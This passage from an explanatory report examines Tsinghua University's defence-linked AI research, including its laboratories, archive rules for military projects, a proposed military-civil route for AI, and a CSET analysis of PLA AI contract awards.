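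Later records do not show whether either laboratory still exists. Neither is on Tsinghua University's published list of 252 research bodies that it had closed by 30 April 2020, or on the information school's list of 32 government-approved research bodies, which has entries as recent as 2024. These absences are weak evidence, because the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems, which You Zheng described in 2018 as one of the university's AI research bases, is also missing from both lists. The second list covers only one school, and a laboratory that the military commissioned might not belong on it.

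The university's list of closed centres names some sensitive partners but conceals another. It includes joint centres with the PLA Navy's general hospital, for marine medicine and rescue, and with China's astronaut training centre. For a centre in the thermal engineering department that ran from 2011 to 2018, asterisks replace the partner's name.

A laboratory's title is also a poor guide to its work. ISDP (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, studied American cooperation with laboratories that China formally designates as defence laboratories. It concedes that separating these from other Chinese laboratories "may, in practice, be a semantic exercise", because many of the others also run classified programmes or work with the PLA.

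### You Zheng's case for shared research

You Zheng's article appeared on 8 June 2018, and the American think tank CNAS published part of it in English the next month as *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). You Zheng argued that military AI and general AI share basic theory and core technology. On this view, a better method for understanding language or recognising objects can help both a hospital and an army, and a university strong in general AI already has much of what the PLA needs. You Zheng considered Tsinghua "duty bound" to serve the national AI strategy.

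The article's main example was the team of Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist known for work on natural language understanding. The team had received more than 100 million yuan, then about $15 million, from the National Defense Frontier Innovation Special Zone, a programme of the CMC Science and Technology Commission. The project covered AI theory and key technologies for future cooperation between humans and machines. CNAS put "combat" in brackets when it translated the project's title, but the Chinese title includes the word for combat operations, so the military purpose was explicit.

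The figure is fairly reliable, since it comes from a senior official of the university that received the money. You Zheng did not give the project's length, so the yearly amount is unknown. It is also unknown whether the project belonged to the High-End Laboratory. The article presents it as the work of Zhang Bo's team, and the money may have arrived before the laboratory existed.

The same team won all three contests in an international competition that Google organised on attacking and defending AI systems. NIIDT's later experiments with reflected light dealt with the same subject. Civilian and military researchers were therefore working on the same problem, which supports You Zheng's argument as far as theory goes, but a method that works in a competition may need years of engineering before soldiers can rely on it.

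### The three-step route

Two years later, You Zheng and three co-authors took up that difficulty in *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which compared AI with nuclear power and solar cells. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a project on military-civil fusion in Guangdong province. The paper lists Tsinghua's "High Technology Laboratory" among its affiliations. This might be a plainer name for one of the two defence laboratories, although nothing in the paper connects them.

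Nuclear power and solar cells both began with well-developed physics, went into military use and then spread to civilian markets. Fang and colleagues date the start of solar cells' military use to the American satellite Vanguard 1, launched in 1958, and of their civilian use to the communications satellite Telstar, launched in 1962. AI, by contrast, had little theory behind it, and its best-known successes, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, came from the civilian side.

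The paper attributes AI's weaknesses to China's civilian market, which was so large that companies could profit by adapting existing technology to one niche after another. They had little reason to solve harder problems, such as making systems reliable or able to explain their results. Fang and colleagues wanted the military to act as a more demanding customer, because its systems must respond quickly, with incomplete information, while an enemy tries to defeat them.

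They proposed a route in three steps:

1. **Direct military use of civilian results.** The military would adapt mature civilian products, such as smart security systems, to its own needs. This would extend their use and quickly expose their faults.
2. **Joint innovation.** Military and civilian researchers would work together on newer subjects, including AI security, to produce general technology that both could use.
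3. **Military demand leading civilian demand.** The armed forces would pay for advanced research that civilian organisations could not or would not do, then release the results to the civilian economy in stages. Possible subjects included intelligent microsystems and biological intelligence.

The paper qualifies You Zheng's earlier argument. Military and civilian users may share a theory, but Fang and colleagues expected AI to move between them less easily than nuclear or solar technology had, because the two groups need very different things from it. A security system in a shopping centre has steady power, a good network connection and plenty of images to learn from, but on a battlefield it might have none of these.

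Fang and colleagues also held that civilian demand alone could not take AI beyond systems that do one kind of task well, but commercial companies have since built language models that handle a very wide range of tasks, and the PLA has sought to use DeepSeek's. Recent practice is therefore much closer to direct military use of civilian results than to development led by military demand.

To carry out the plan, the paper recommended a new kind of research organisation with authority over both military and civilian resources, which the State Council and the CMC would guide together. Scientists could hold joint appointments, and military and civilian staff would receive equal pay for equal work. The paper also called for research on the ethics of military AI, including who is responsible when a system causes harm. The proposal came only two years after You Zheng described the High-End Laboratory,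 which suggests that such laboratories had not solved the coordination problem.

### Defence projects in the university's archives

Tsinghua's filing rules are better evidence that it still does defence research. The university adopted two sets of these rules in June 2017, the month it launched the Peak Technologies Laboratory, and revised both on 3 June 2025.

Tsinghua University's (2025) rules on project archives cover work that the military assigns to the university and wants archived. This includes scientific research, developing technology, building research platforms and developing particular models of equipment, so some of it can go well beyond basic science. An office in the university's research administration, called Xianjinyuan for short (roughly "advanced institute"), manages defence projects.

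The filing follows a yearly cycle. Each January, the research administration lists the defence projects that passed their final review the previous year and notifies the teams. Between March and May, its staff and the archivists visit the teams to check their files and ask for corrections. The teams must hand over their files by 30 June. A complete file can include the contract and budget, laboratory records, chip layouts, prototypes, test results and reports from users.

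Archivists keep the files in a storeroom for classified material. Anyone at the university who wants to see a file needs signatures from the project leader and the department's head of secrecy, and may not photograph it. Copying requires the same approvals and must be done in a designated room.

A companion set of rules from Tsinghua University (2025) covers administrative records, including applications for defence laboratories, approvals, appointments, evaluations and framework agreements with defence organisations. Xianjinyuan keeps these records for five years before sending them to the archive. If the High-End Laboratory is still operating, the documents that would prove it are probably in these files, which would help explain why public lists are so uninformative.

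The university would have little reason to revise such detailed procedures if it had abandoned defence research. But the rules do not name either laboratory, mention AI or give a number of projects, so they are evidence only that the university still does defence research of some kind.

### Civilian and international work

Most of what Tsinghua publicly reports about its AI research is civilian. The information school lists laboratories for large language models, AI chips, and robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, all of which Beijing's city government approved in 2024. It also lists one that the education ministry and Microsoft set up in 2004. Boeing had a joint research centre with the university from 2010 to 2016.

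Tsinghua scientists are also prominent in international work on AI safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), helped start a series of dialogues in 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants called on governments to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use.

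The university's centre for international security (CISS) has discussed AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. By June 2026 the two had held 14 rounds of talks, according to CISS, and had published reports on what each side means by key AI terms. A CISS report that month included an essay on US-Chinese competition and cooperation in military AI.

Despite this openness, the university still faces suspicion abroad. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which assesses Chinese universities by their defence links, rates Tsinghua "very high" risk. In September 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives cited Tsinghua's ties to the defence industry in a report on federally funded research. McFaul and colleagues note that the University of California, Berkeley then ended its partnership with Tsinghua, and warn that blanket restrictions on such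 partnerships could also damage American science.

Chinese officials have in turn criticised American military AI. Asked about American operations in Venezuela and Iran on 11 March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that unrestricted military use of AI, with algorithms deciding who lives and dies, erodes ethical restraint in war. His remarks, reported in Tencent News' *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, did not address the military work of Chinese universities.

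### How far civilian suppliers serve the PLA

Contracts show what the PLA buys, while announcements and filing rules show only that a university is willing to work with the military. For a September 2025 CSET study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, then checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as AI software.

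1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to any parent organisations the subsidiaries disclosed. They counted any company that did not report state ownership as a "nontraditional vendor", a category roughly equivalent to private firms.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more awards | Total stated value | Average contract |
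|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Private firms | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Private firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups, but state firms earned far more. The largest state winner, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. Of the 15 organisations with the most awards, 11 were state firms or research institutions with defence ties. The earnings totals leave out many contracts because more than a quarter of the notices gave no price.

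Some of the private firms that widen the PLA's choice of suppliers have close ties to the state and the defence industry. iFlytek Digital, the most successful, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the voice-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, has a founder who came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments have invested heavily in the company.

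All three groups won between 61% and 63% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state firms face real competition. These rates probably overstate the chance of winning, because each notice lists only the three strongest bids and the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice.

Universities and research institutes won 423 contracts. Almost half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties. One of the seven, Northwestern Polytechnical University, won 33. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. East China Normal University, which the Australian institute rates as low risk, won five, so a university's reputation doesn't reliably show whether it sells to the PLA.

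One of Tsinghua's contracts was for a prototype that models the behaviour of several cooperating agents, which could be robots or simulated units. Another was for software that generates "adversarial" virtual targets for drones. This could mean images designed to fool a drone's recognition software, or enemy targets in an exercise. Either way, the PLA could use the software to test how well drones find their targets, so this was applied military work.

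Seven contracts in two years is a small number for a university of Tsinghua's size. At the average price for research institutions, they would have totalled about $1.1 million, compared with about $15 million for Zhang Bo's project alone. The military may award such grants without a public tender, in which case the study would omit the largest part of Tsinghua's defence work.

For every supplier, the study covers only public notices, which are a small fraction of the PLA's purchases, and leaves out classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues do not treat the notices as representative of all military AI buying.

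The notices also don't show whether fusion policy caused the pattern. Two-thirds of the private firms were founded after 2010, when Beijing was opening the arms industry to civilian companies, but China's technology sector was also growing quickly then, and many of these firms might have sold to the PLA without any special policy. The notices start in 2023, six years after Xi's fusion commission began work, so there is no earlier period for comparison.
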